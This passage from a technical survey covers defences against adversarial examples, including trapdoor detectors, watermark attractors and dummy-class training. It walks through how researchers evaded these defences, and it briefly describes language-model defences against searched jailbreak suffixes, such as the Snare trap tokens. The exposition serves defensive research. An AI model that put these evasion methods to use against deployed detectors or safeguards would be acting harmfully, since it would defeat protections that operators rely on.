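Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, offered to test the defence after a conference had accepted Shan and colleagues' paper, and they gave him their code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports that he completely broke the baseline version two and a half hours after first looking at the code, and that he recorded his screen throughout.

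He began with the two-goal method described earlier, with similarity to the trapdoor's signature as the penalty:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda\,\cos\big(h(x+\delta), S_\Delta\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, L is its cross-entropy loss, h is the layer that the detector uses, and the limit ε is 8/255. After 100 steps of gradient descent, the detector's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The defenders had reported at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which used perturbations 6.3 times as large. They had also tried this objective without success, and Carlini could not explain why it worked for him.

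The attack's sensitivity to the weight λ may be part of the answer. Carlini found 5 too small, 10 too large and 8 about right. If the weight is too small, the attack keeps pushing a picture towards the wrong label after it is already misclassified, and the detector catches it. If the weight is too large, the picture easily passes the detector but keeps its correct label. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attacker uses up part of the limited perturbation on a goal already met. They add that the best weight may change during the search, in which case no single value works throughout.

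### Selective and orthogonal steps

At each step, Carlini's improved attack pursues one of two objectives instead of combining them with a weight. If the network still labels the picture correctly, the attacker takes a step that raises the classifier's loss. If the picture is already misclassified, the attacker takes a step that lowers its similarity to the trapdoor. Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, later named this method selective projected gradient descent.

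The two kinds of step can undo each other. A step that changes the label may also make the picture look more like the trapdoor, and the next step may restore both. Orthogonal projected gradient descent avoids this by removing from each step the part that affects the other goal. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss and d the gradient of the similarity score. The part of a that leaves the similarity unchanged is

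$$a_{\perp} = a - \frac{a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

Suppose a picture has only two colour values, with a = (3, 4) and d = (2, 1). Then a·d = 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 and ‖d‖² = 5, so the attacker subtracts (10/5) × d = (4, 2) from a and gets (−1, 2). This is at right angles to d, since −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0.

The same calculation works for a step against the detector. The attacker subtracts the part of d that lies along a, which is 0.4 × (3, 4), leaving (0.8, −0.6). The attacker then moves in the opposite direction to lower the similarity. The table shows the effect of each kind of step per unit of step size, for steps small enough that the gradients barely change.

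| Step | Direction | Change in classifier's loss | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, against the classifier | (3, 4) | +25 | +10 |
| Orthogonal, against the classifier | (−1, 2) | +5 | 0 |
| Plain, against the detector | (−2, −1) | −10 | −5 |
| Orthogonal, against the detector | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | −1 |

Each orthogonal step makes slower progress toward its own goal but does not undo progress toward the other. Carlini's version projected only the steps against the classifier, while Bryniarski and colleagues project both kinds. In practice, projection only approximately stops the steps from undoing each other, because the gradients change as the picture changes and the attacker must keep pulling the picture back inside the perturbation limit.

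Both papers misprint the formula. Carlini divides by ‖a‖‖d‖ instead of ‖d‖², and Bryniarski and colleagues write the projection the wrong way round. In the example, the step against the classifier would still raise the similarity, by about 5.5 with Carlini's formula and by 6 with the other. The papers' descriptions in words match the version given here.

The method fails if a and d point in exactly the same direction, because the subtraction then leaves zero and the attacker can't move towards a wrong label without also moving towards the trapdoor. A perfect trap would align the two gradients in this way around every clean picture. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so removing one direction leaves 3,071 others, and one signature restricts the attacker little unless the two gradients nearly coincide.

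Against the baseline trapdoor defence, Carlini's improved attack cut the detector's AUC to 0.02 within the original limit of 8/255. At a false positive rate of 10%, the true positive rate was 0%. Attacked pictures nearly always looked less suspicious to the detector than clean ones. A defender might respond by also flagging pictures that are unusually unlike the trapdoor. The attacker could then stop once the similarity reached the average for clean pictures, as Joe and colleagues did in their own white-box test.

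### Attacking without the signature

The defence had also claimed to resist attackers who can read the network but don't know the signature. Carlini's answer was to estimate it. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on many pictures and averages the representations of the results:

$$\tilde S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(A(x))\big]$$

If the trapdoor works as intended, these attacks all land near the signature, so their average is close to it. The attacker then runs the improved attack with that average in place of the true signature. The more reliably a trapdoor catches ordinary attacks, the more accurately an attacker can estimate its signature this way, so keeping the signature secret gives little protection.

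Carlini also argues more generally that if an attacker can find two adversarial versions of a picture whose representations are at right angles, and submits one of them at random, the detector can't catch more than half of such attacks. This is true only if the detector's threshold is at least about 0.71. A signature halfway between two perpendicular vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so a detector with a lower threshold could catch both versions.

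### The defenders' reply

Shan and colleagues included the break in the final version of their paper, along with two possible remedies. They tested the remedies on MNIST against two attacks they had devised with Carlini. The oracle signature attack assumes that the attacker knows the trapdoor exactly. The vault attack estimates the signature from ordinary adversarial examples, and uses clustering when a label has several trapdoors. Both attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps.

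One remedy is to compare only a random subset of neurons and to keep changing the subset. This is feasible because the trapdoor leaves traces throughout the later layers. On traffic signs, a signature built from about 900 randomly chosen neurons still detected more than 96% of standard attacks. Comparing subsets could help because an attacked picture may differ from the trapdoor's signature overall but match it closely on a few neurons. For example, if four neurons have the values (1, 1, 4, 0) for an attacked picture and (2, 2, 0, 4) in the signature, the cosine similarity is only 0.19 across all four but 1 on the first two.

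The other remedy is to train the model with several trapdoors for each label, so that they cover more of the feature space and attacks have fewer ways to avoid them.

The oracle attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time without random subsets, and about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference to the oracle attack's success rate. Random subsets and several trapdoors together brought the vault attack's success rate below 40%. Each figure comes from 50 attacks, ten on each of five models, so a rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way.

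An attack that works four times in ten is still a serious problem, and the attacks could probably be stronger. An attacker who knew about the random subsets could draw many of them during the search and lower the average similarity across them. Shan and colleagues do not report trying this. They attribute their limited tests to a lack of time and write that "clearly much more work is needed" on both attacks and defences. Carlini did not test the amended version and left its robustness as an open question.

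### Success rates with some neurons left out

Bryniarski and colleagues partly addressed that question in 2021 by attacking a CIFAR-10 version of the defence that ignores a random set of neurons, using the defenders' own pre-trained models. The attackers had full access to the detector, which ignored the same neurons when it built the signature and when it checked new pictures. The attack therefore did not test a defence that changes the selection unpredictably from one input to the next.

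SR@N is the share of attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold gives a false positive rate of N%. To succeed, an attack must make the model output a randomly chosen wrong label and must also escape the detector. A higher false positive rate makes this harder, but no practical system could accept a rate of 50%, which means rejecting half of all clean images. The two perturbation limits, 0.01 and 0.031, correspond to about 2.6 and 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

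| Attack | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.01, 50% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |

Bryniarski and colleagues give the attack success rate in the original evaluation as 2%. In their text, they claim a success rate above 99.9% for their own attack, even at a 50% false positive rate, but their table gives 92% and 93%. They sent the altered images to the defenders, who confirmed that the detector missed them.

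The choice between the two methods hardly mattered at the realistic false positive rate. It mattered a good deal at 50%, where an attacked picture had to look less suspicious to the detector than the typical clean one. Orthogonal steps are not always better, though. Against another detector, which uses a separate network to examine the classifier's activations, selective steps succeeded 83% of the time at the smaller limit and orthogonal steps only 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn other researchers against applying their attack to new defences without adapting it.

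### Trapdoors since 2021

Researchers have since applied the idea to other problems more often than they have retested the original detector. The survey of vision defences by Chattopadhyay and colleagues still listed the detector in 2025. It repeats the original claims, including robustness to adaptive attacks, and does not mention that Carlini broke the defence.

*Trap-MID* (2024) uses trapdoors meant to mislead model inversion attacks, which reconstruct private training pictures, such as faces, from a trained network. The paper includes an adaptive attack much like Carlini's, with extra terms that push the reconstructed pictures away from the trapdoor signatures and towards ordinary public pictures.

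*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a decoy during training. Networks tend to learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, so the defence adds a shortcut branch to absorb the backdoor early on. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned samples that the network learns more slowly. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 test, that attack had a success rate of 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it.

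"Honeypot" also has another meaning in work on language models. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) use it for answers that automated judges tend to rate as harmful but that are useless in practice. They train a model to avoid both these and truly harmful answers, and to favour the useless ones if it cannot avoid both. The aim is to limit the damage from a successful attack, and the method has no detector for trapped attacks.

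*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the original trapdoor idea. It defends language models against attackers who search for a string of tokens, or word fragments, that makes the model comply when appended to a harmful request. The defenders pick 100 rare tokens and fine-tune the model so that the search drifts towards them. Strings containing these tokens are supposed to fail, and if one succeeds, the unusual tokens in the prompt reveal the attack.

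Across three models and five attacks, the share of attempts that succeeded without detection fell from 53% to 1%. Most of that improvement came from attacks failing, since only 8.27% succeeded against the defended models. The detector traced 87.9% of those successes, but this average depends heavily on one attack. Each pairing of model and attack had 100 requests, which gives about 124 successes in total. One attack accounted for 91 of these, and the detector traced them all. It traced about 18 of the 33 successes from the other four attacks.

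An attacker who knew the list of trap tokens could leave them out of the search, much as Carlini's attack leaves out the trapdoor's direction. Du and colleagues report that, in their own tests, *Snare* remains effective against adaptive attackers who change their search strategy.

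## Attractors and how an attacker can remove them

The definition of a trapdoor does not require attacks to move towards it, so Zhang and colleagues added this requirement when they defined their own device, the attractor. An attractor is a point with a neighbourhood in which the gradient of the attacker's objective always points towards it.

### A condition on the attacker's gradient

Let L be the function that the attacker tries to increase. A point x₀ in the space of pictures is a μ-attractor if it has a neighbourhood, called its basin, in which every x satisfies

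$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; x_0 - x\big) \ge 1-\mu$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradient points straight at x₀, so μ sets how far the gradient may deviate from that direction. A μ of 0.2 allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees. Attackers who want to lower a class score follow the opposite gradient from those who want to raise it, so the defender needs attractors for both.

A trapdoor is defined by the label it produces, whereas an attractor is a location defined only by the gradient around it. This definition ensures that an attacker, at least one who follows L, enters the hostile region. It doesn't require the network to give a wrong label there, and whether the defender can recognise pictures that arrive there depends on how the attractor is constructed.

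An attacker who follows some other function may not encounter any attractors. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider attackers who see only the predicted label and choose a direction using the share of nearby images that get each label. On handwritten digits, the gradient of the class score usually had a cosine above 0.8 with the direction to the nearest attractor. For the share of nearby labels, the cosine exceeded 0.1 on just over half of the images. That is more than chance would give in 784 dimensions, but a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. Both measurements were made on clean images, not at the points an attack passes through.

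### Adding a watermark decoder to the classifier

A digital watermark is a message hidden in a picture, and a decoder measures how strongly a picture carries each of a list of possible messages. Zhang and colleagues assign one message to each class and add the decoder's outputs W to the classifier's outputs C:

$$M(x) = \frac{C(x)+W(x)}{|C(x)+W(x)|}$$

An attacker who raises the "dog" score of M also tends to raise the picture's score for the "dog" watermark, without knowing that the watermark exists. The detector uses only the watermark scores. It flags a picture if the highest score is unusually high, which suggests an attack aimed at a chosen class. It also flags a picture if the lowest score is unusually low, which suggests an attack meant to move the picture away from its correct class. In that case, the defender can often recover the correct label, since it is probably the one whose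 watermark score the attacker has pushed down. The detector also flags pictures whose scores are unusually spread out.

The researchers used two watermarking schemes. One of them, spread spectrum, compares the picture with one fixed pattern per class, using a weighted sum of squared differences. A ten-class model therefore has only ten patterns to act as attractors.

Quantisation index modulation (QIM) places an attractor for every class close to every picture. Each message has one bit per colour value, and a 0 and a 1 each have their own set of evenly spaced target values. With a step size of 3, the targets for a 0 are 1.5, 7.5, 13.5 and so on, and the targets for a 1 are 4.5, 10.5, 16.5 and so on. A colour value of 100 is 2.5 away from the nearest target for a 0 (97.5) and 0.5 away from the nearest target for a 1 (100.5). Except at the ends of the range, no colour value has to move by more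 than 3 to match any message perfectly. Zhang and colleagues combined this with a second step size of 128, which has only one target for a 0 (64) and one for a 1 (192), and so adds long, gentle slopes to the short ripples.

### Small outputs with steep slopes

The decoder has to steer attacks without changing the labels of ordinary pictures. It can do this because the label depends on the size of the outputs, while the attack depends on their slope. If the classifier gives the correct class 0.99 and the next class 0.005, a decoder whose scores differ by at most 0.1 cannot change the predicted class. But those scores can still have a steep slope if they rise and fall within a few colour levels. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the classifier had much larger outputs than the decoder but much smaller gradients.

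Part of this advantage probably comes from measuring at clean pictures, where a confident classifier's gradient is almost zero and the decoder's can easily exceed it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it grows from 0.001 when p is 0.999 to about 0.5 as the attack nears the boundary between two classes.

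In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded how much each component contributed to the fall in the correct class's score. The results formed two clusters. The decoder accounted for most of the change in the larger cluster, and the classifier accounted for most of it in the smaller one. Zhang et al. interpret the smaller cluster as pictures that started near a class boundary.

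### Attacks unaware of the construction

On CIFAR-10, adding a QIM decoder lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 90.1% to 90.0%. With the detector and label recovery also switched on, at a 0.5% false positive rate, clean accuracy was 89.6%.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 18 known attacks that followed the gradient of the combined model and ignored the detector. The table shows four of them on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%. PGD and the momentum attack could change each colour value by up to about 25 on the 0–255 scale, three times the usual limit.

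| Attack | Wrong label, no defence | Wrong label, with attractors | Wrong label and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool, which seeks the nearest class boundary | 100% | 99.5% | 1.9% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 100% | 100% | 8.3% |
| OptMargin, which seeks wrong labels that survive small changes | 100% | 100% | 18.1% |

On these photographs, the attractors hardly stopped attacks from getting pictures mislabelled, and nearly all the protection came from detection. On handwritten digits, the attractors also interfered with the attack's search, cutting the share of pictures that PGD could get mislabelled from 100% to 6.9%.

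The paper's main comparison is with three earlier detectors, which let through between 78.5% and 98.5% of DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10. But the ranking depends on the attack. One of the three, which measures the local dimensionality of the data, let through none of the momentum attacks, while the attractors let through 8.3%.

Momentum attacks average the gradients of successive steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this averaging smooths out short ripples in the score, and they included the larger step size for this reason.

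### Unstitching and merging

Nearly all of this depends on the attacker attacking the model as a whole. With white-box access, the attacker can remove the decoder and attack the classifier alone, as with the weighted-sum model. PGD fools that classifier every time, and nothing makes the resulting changes resemble a watermark, so they should mostly stay in the benign region.

To prevent this, the researchers merged the two networks. They gave the classifier and the decoder the same hidden layers, which turn a picture x into a feature representation h, and separate final layers with eleven outputs each. They then trained the two in alternation. The classifier's final layer learned to sort photographs into ten classes and to put every watermark pattern into the eleventh. The decoder's final layer learned to identify the ten watermarks and to put every photograph into its own eleventh class.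 After training, they added the two final layers together and deleted the eleventh output. With A for the weights and b for the offsets,

$$(A_0 h + b_0) + (A_1 h + b_1) = (A_0 + A_1)\,h + (b_0 + b_1)$$

so the merged layer gives exactly the sum of the two sets of scores. The result looks like an ordinary network. A merged weight of 0.7 could be 0.5 + 0.2 or 1.0 − 0.3, and nothing in the network shows which. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.1%.

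An attacker may not need to split the sum into its original parts, which may be impossible. Three other methods look plausible, and Zhang and colleagues report testing none of them.

An attacker can see the shared layers and could train a new final layer on top of them using labelled photographs. A few thousand photographs might be enough, because the shared layers already extract most of the features the classifier needs. The new classifier would not have been trained to score watermarks, but changes designed to fool it might still disturb the watermark features by accident.

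An attacker can also remove the attractors by using the detector, which needs the watermark scores. If the detector computes these scores with the decoder's final layer, anyone who obtains that layer can subtract it from the merged final layer and recover the classifier exactly. The tests on the merged model assume the attacker does not use the detector's parameters.

The third route comes from the researchers' own criticism of trapdoors. A trapdoor adds the same pattern to every picture, so an attacker might recover it by averaging, and Carlini estimated the trapdoor signature in much this way. QIM avoids the problem because its attractors depend on the picture, but the merged model uses spread spectrum, which has one fixed pattern per class. An attacker could find the direction of that pattern by averaging the gradient of a class score over many photographs, and then remove that direction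 from each step, as in orthogonal projected gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that someone could bypass the merging, though they know of no effective method. They concede that they have no rigorous formulation showing that the two parts cannot be separated, and that their method would be hard to extend to more complex designs. Cryptographic ways of hiding a program's workings might offer a guarantee, but they consider these too computationally demanding.

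### Attacks computed on another network

Merging also does nothing against an attacker who trains a substitute classifier. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them to the real classifier. The substitute has no attractors, so its gradients never lead towards them.

Zhang and colleagues tested a strong version, with substitutes of the same architecture trained on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

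| Attack on the substitute | No defence | Merged model | Merged model with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, the one-step forerunner of PGD | 76.1% | 73.3% | 12.6% |
| PGD | 62.9% | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 75.7% | 73.9% | 20.1% |

The attractors made almost no difference. The checker is a second, adversarially trained classifier, and the defender rejects any picture that the checker and the merged model label differently. This helps because an attack that fools both networks must usually also make them give the same wrong label.

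The improvement in the last column is thus due to adversarial training, which needs no attractors. The combination may also reject many clean pictures. The researchers expect few false alarms but give no false positive rate for it. Suppose the checker had the 87.3% clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for their adversarially trained network. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the merged model, exactly one of the two would be right on about 21% of clean pictures, and the defender would reject all of these. The true figure would be lower, since both networks probably fail on many of the same pictures. An attacker who knew about the checker could also train a substitute for it and attack both substitutes at once, which the paper does not test.

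### Smoothing away the attractors

Zhang and colleagues tested some attackers who knew how the defence worked but not which watermarks it used. One group used only the model's predicted labels, not its scores, and made up to 40,000 queries per image. Against the unmerged model on CIFAR-10, 5.3% of these attacks succeeded undetected.

A more damaging attack followed an averaged gradient. An attacker can average over time, by adding momentum, or over space, by taking the mean gradient at several random points around the current picture. A ripple in the score pushes in opposite directions at different points, so its contributions tend to cancel. The classifier's own gradient remains if it changes more slowly. The researchers added both kinds of averaging to PGD and let each colour value move by a different amount instead of using only the sign of its gradient.

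The table gives the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 that produced a wrong label and escaped detection.

| Attack | Unmerged model, QIM | Merged model, spread spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepFool | 2.0% | 38.5% |
| OptMargin | 18.9% | 29.9% |
| PGD with momentum | 22.5% | 44.3% |
| PGD averaged over nearby points | 6.9% | 46.0% |
| PGD with both | 24.3% | 46.2% |

The false positive rate is 0.5% throughout the first column and for the three smoothed attacks in the second. The paper does not give the rate for the ordinary attacks on the merged model. If the detector was set to flag more pictures in those tests, the jump from 2.3% to 46.2% overstates the effect of smoothing.

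Ordinary PGD also makes the merged model look more robust than it is, since DeepFool got past the defence 38.5% of the time with no knowledge of it. Zhang and colleagues say they could stop DeepFool by also rejecting images whose top two scores are nearly equal, because it stops just past the class boundary. An attacker could respond by pushing the image a little further past the boundary.

A determined attacker may succeed even more often than 46.2% of the time. The smoothed attacks restarted until they found a wrong label, but not when the detector would have caught the result. If each attempt had an independent 46.2% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 84% of the time. Real attempts on one picture are not independent, so the gain would probably be smaller.

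The merged model uses spread spectrum and the unmerged one uses QIM, so the comparison can't show whether merging itself weakened the defence. The researchers attribute the difference to the watermark, saying that QIM's mixture of step sizes keeps misleading an attacker who looks at a smoother surface. This explains the first column better than the second. The exact spread-spectrum score is a smooth bowl around each pattern, with no ripples for averaging to cancel. But the merged network only learns to approximate that score, and its gradients near real photographs may be irregular or depend little on the watermarks.

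Testing an unmerged spread-spectrum model under the same attacks would have helped to separate the two explanations. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides the nearest evidence, comparing the two schemes without merging. In its setting, a seller gives every buyer the same classifier with a different set of attractors. A malicious buyer attacks one copy, seeing only its predicted labels, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on another buyer's copy. The table shows how often adversarial examples from one CIFAR-10 copy worked on another, for three of these label-only attacks.

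| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately, no attractors | 5.5% | 5.8% | 27.0% |
| Different spread-spectrum attractors | 40.1% | 47.7% | 39.1% |
| Different QIM attractors | 3.7% | 2.5% | 9.2% |

An attack that carries over to another copy has probably exploited the classifier, the only thing the copies share. By that measure, even without merging, spread spectrum let through four to nineteen times as many attacks as QIM. The researchers attribute this to spread spectrum adding too few attractors to affect every picture. The choice of watermark therefore probably accounts for a good part of the merged model's weakness, though the two papers measure different things and use slightly different decoders. Nobody has shown how much merging adds to that weakness.

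### Buyers who pool their copies

Giving each buyer different attractors creates another way to remove them. Buyers who pool their copies can average the outputs. The classifier is the same in every copy and survives the averaging, while the attractors point in different directions and partly cancel. Leaving aside the rescaling of the outputs, the average of n copies is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i(x) = C(x) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i(x)$$

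If the gradients of n decoders are roughly perpendicular and equal in length, their average is shorter than each one by a factor of about √n. When each decoder's gradient is five times as long as the classifier's, the attacker needs about 25 copies for the average decoder gradient to match the classifier's in length. The gradients of different QIM copies were close to perpendicular.

In the experiments, the colluding buyers could reconstruct the parameters of their copies. They attacked the average of those copies and kept only the examples that fooled every copy. Their success against another buyer's copy rose steadily with the number of copies they held.

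*Adaptive Attractors*, the same group's response, makes the decoder's weight depend on the gap between the classifier's top two scores. The weight is high when the gap is very small, where attacks tend to evade the attractors, and when it is large, where the decoder can be strong without changing the label. It is close to zero in between. With this change, the success of the averaging attack levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. The success of a second attack, which searches along the class boundary, was still rising slowly at ten copies, the most the researchers could test. They designed the averaging attack for fixed weights, and neither attack tries to exploit the new rule. An attacker who knew that the decoder has almost no weight at medium gaps could concentrate the search there. The researchers argue that such a search would loop without making progress, but they do not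 test one.

### Attractors in other forms

No outside researcher appears to have published an attack on the watermark-decoder construction, so all the adaptive results come from its designers. Other researchers have broken a related defence.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) places attractors in the model's reported scores instead of in the space of images. It defends against attackers who can only query a model and read its scores, and who keep any change that reduces the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. The defender divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and, in the simplest version, reverses the order within each one. With τ = 6, a true margin of 4 is reported as 2 and a true margin of 2 is reported as 4, so an attacker who lowers the true margin from 4 to 2 sees it rise and rejects the change.

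An attacker who knows this can keep the changes that seem to make things worse. The defence's designers responded with a wavy curve that misleads only in some places. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) removed much of this curve's benefit by switching direction whenever progress stalled. On ImageNet photographs with one standard network, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% for the wavy curve and from 79.9% to 17.5% for the simple one.

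Their own replacement breaks the curve into disconnected pieces, so neither direction is reliable for long. Its worst result on the same network was 66.3%, against an attack that sometimes accepts a step that looks bad. But that attack is weak in general, since it left the undefended network at 61.5%, whereas the standard attack reduced it to 3.1%. The 66.3% is therefore little evidence of what a good adaptive attack would achieve.

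*Snare*, which defends language models with rare trap tokens, shares an author with the original attractor paper and keeps its central condition. During fine-tuning, Du and colleagues penalise the model unless the attacker's gradient favours some trap token over every ordinary token by a set margin. They then tested an attacker that avoids the trap tokens, using one gradient-based attack on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

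This attack succeeded on 28 of 100 harmful requests without the defence and on none with it, although only 20% of the attacker's final prompts contained a trap token. When the attacker banned all 100 trap tokens from the search, only 1% of the final prompts contained one, and the attack still never succeeded, even after 4,000 steps. Most of the resistance to this attack therefore seems to come from some effect of the fine-tuning other than the traps. Du and colleagues did not try the same ban with another attack, which would have been a harder test because it succeeded 94% of the time on the undefended model.

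Du and colleagues also tested the defended models with attack strings that had worked on the undefended versions, and none succeeded. The image classifier with attractors failed the comparable transfer test because its merged network still made many of the same mistakes as an ordinary one.

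## Dummy classes for adversarial inputs

A defender can reserve a region for adversarial inputs by adding output classes to the classifier. The classifier then detects these inputs itself, without a trapdoor or watermark decoder.

### A single class for all attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested an early version of this idea by Grosse and colleagues. The defender attacks an ordinary network with N classes, labels the resulting adversarial examples as class N + 1, and trains a new network on these and the original pictures. On handwritten digits, the new network recognised 98.5% of fresh adversarial examples when the attacker had computed them on the old network. On CIFAR-10, even under this condition, catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures.

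Carlini and Wagner then attacked the new network directly. Their attack aims for a chosen wrong label t and lowers

$$\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t$$

until t has the highest logit. The extra class is one of the rivals that t has to beat, so the attack avoids it without any modification. It succeeded on every digit. The average size of the changes, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

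Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector built as a separate network by turning it into an extra class of the classifier. They multiplied the classifier's highest logit by one plus the detector's score and used the result as output N + 1, which is the largest output when the detector's score is positive. They could then attack the combined system as a single network, and again they always succeeded.

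*Defending Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Barton, Jatho and Berzins, 2021), a report for the US Navy, proposes a "barrier class" that covers the sparse parts of the feature space between dense groups of data. The classifier can then assign an input in one of these gaps to the barrier class, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to give it a real label.

An attacker's search can pass freely through a barrier of this kind because the defender sees only the final image. The barrier can still make the attacker travel further to reach a region with a wrong label, so its value depends on whether that extra distance exceeds the perturbation limit. Grosse and colleagues' extra class added very little distance, though they trained it on adversarial examples and were not trying to fill the gaps.

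### Pairing each class with a dummy

Adding one dummy class for each real class lets the defender either reject a suspicious picture or try to recover its correct label, whereas a single extra class only allows rejection. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) uses dummy classes to try to recover the label, in a method called Target Training. The network has 2K outputs for K classes and is trained on every picture twice, once with its real label i and once with the label i + K. To classify a new picture, the defender adds up the two probabilities in each pair and picks the pair with the highest total.

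The network can't distinguish the two copies, so it splits its confidence between them. An attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the top output then needs to change the input very little. In nine of Lindqvist's ten examples of attacked digits, the probabilities of the real class and its partner were within 0.02 of each other. The attack had stopped at the boundary between the two classes, and adding their probabilities still gave the correct digit.

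On CIFAR-10, accuracy under one such attack was 86.2%, compared with 8.9% for an undefended network. Clean accuracy was 86.7%, so the attack had hardly changed the pictures. Accuracy rose slightly, from 85.6% to 86.2%, when the attack ran for 100,000 steps instead of 1,000. Lindqvist attributes this to the attack being misdirected into the paired class. It also means that the test provided little evidence of how larger changes would affect the network.

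Because PGD does not look for the smallest change, Lindqvist trained the network to put adversarial examples from attacks like it in the paired class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then at least 72.1% under attacks with full access to the network. But accuracy fell to 36.8% for PGD and 34.7% for another attack when she computed the attacks on an undefended network and submitted them to the defended one. An attacker with less access should not do better. The defended network's gradients probably led attacks into the paired class, while the undefended network's gradients led to real mistakes.

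Lindqvist named targeted attacks as a way to defeat the defence and excluded them from the threat model. In a later version, *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021), Lindqvist tested attacks aimed at randomly chosen wrong labels and found them much weaker than untargeted ones. The next defence of this type relied on a similar result.

### Two-hot labels in DUCAT

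DUCAT (Dummy Classes-based Adversarial Training) is a 2024 method that adds dummy classes to adversarial training. Adversarial training usually requires a network to give a picture and its attacked version the same label. DUCAT's designers argue that this requirement is too strict and lowers accuracy on clean pictures. In their experiments with several forms of adversarial training, up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures persistently failed to meet it.

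DUCAT therefore doubles the last layer, so that each real class y has a dummy class y + K. A clean picture of a cat gets a training label with a weight of 0.75 on "cat" and 0.25 on "dummy cat". The attacked version has a weight of 1 on "dummy cat". With p for the network's probabilities, x for the clean picture and x′ for the attacked one, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[0.75\log p_y(x) + 0.25\log p_{y+K}(x)\big] - \tfrac12\log p_{y+K}(x')$$

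If a dummy class wins when the network is in use, the defender replaces it with the real class it is paired with.

The designers call these "two-hot" labels because the weight can be split between two classes. At the chosen settings, only the labels for clean pictures are split. They got the best results with a weight of 0.7 to 0.8 on the real class for clean pictures and 0.9 to 1 on the dummy class for attacked ones.

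The method doesn't separate clean and attacked pictures completely because a trial version that did so failed under AutoAttack. In that version, clean pictures had all their weight on the real class and attacked pictures had all of theirs on the dummy. Accuracy was very high on clean pictures and under 10-step PGD, the attack used in training, but collapsed under AutoAttack. The network had apparently learned to recognise that version of PGD. The finished method can overfit in the same way. It begins with ordinary adversarial training and switches to two-hot labels at epoch 105 of 130 on CIFAR-10. Switching five epochs earlier could produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between accuracy under the training attack and under AutoAttack.

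The weight of 0.25 also affects which class an attack is likely to reach. A network that matched the label exactly would give "cat" three times the probability of "dummy cat", so their logits would differ by only ln 3, or about 1.1. Training pushes the logits of all other classes far below both. For a typical clean picture, the dummy class therefore ranks second, well ahead of the rest, and raising its logit is the easiest way to change the top output.

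The designers compared DUCAT with plain adversarial training on both ResNet-18, the mid-sized network from earlier sections, and the larger WideResNet-28-10.

| Network and dataset | Clean, plain | Clean, DUCAT | AutoAttack, plain | AutoAttack, DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% | 90.02% | 50.96% | 58.77% |
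| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 70.71% | 25.02% | 25.20% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 56.18% | 17.07% | 18.68% |

Methods that improve robust accuracy usually lower clean accuracy, so gaining 12 points of robust accuracy and 6 of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be remarkable. On the two datasets with more classes, nearly all of the gain was in clean accuracy. Adding DUCAT to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances the two goals, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by only half a point and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. DUCAT's designers think the adversarial images TRADES trains on lie too close to class boundaries to form good dummy classes.

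### Why the usual attack falls short

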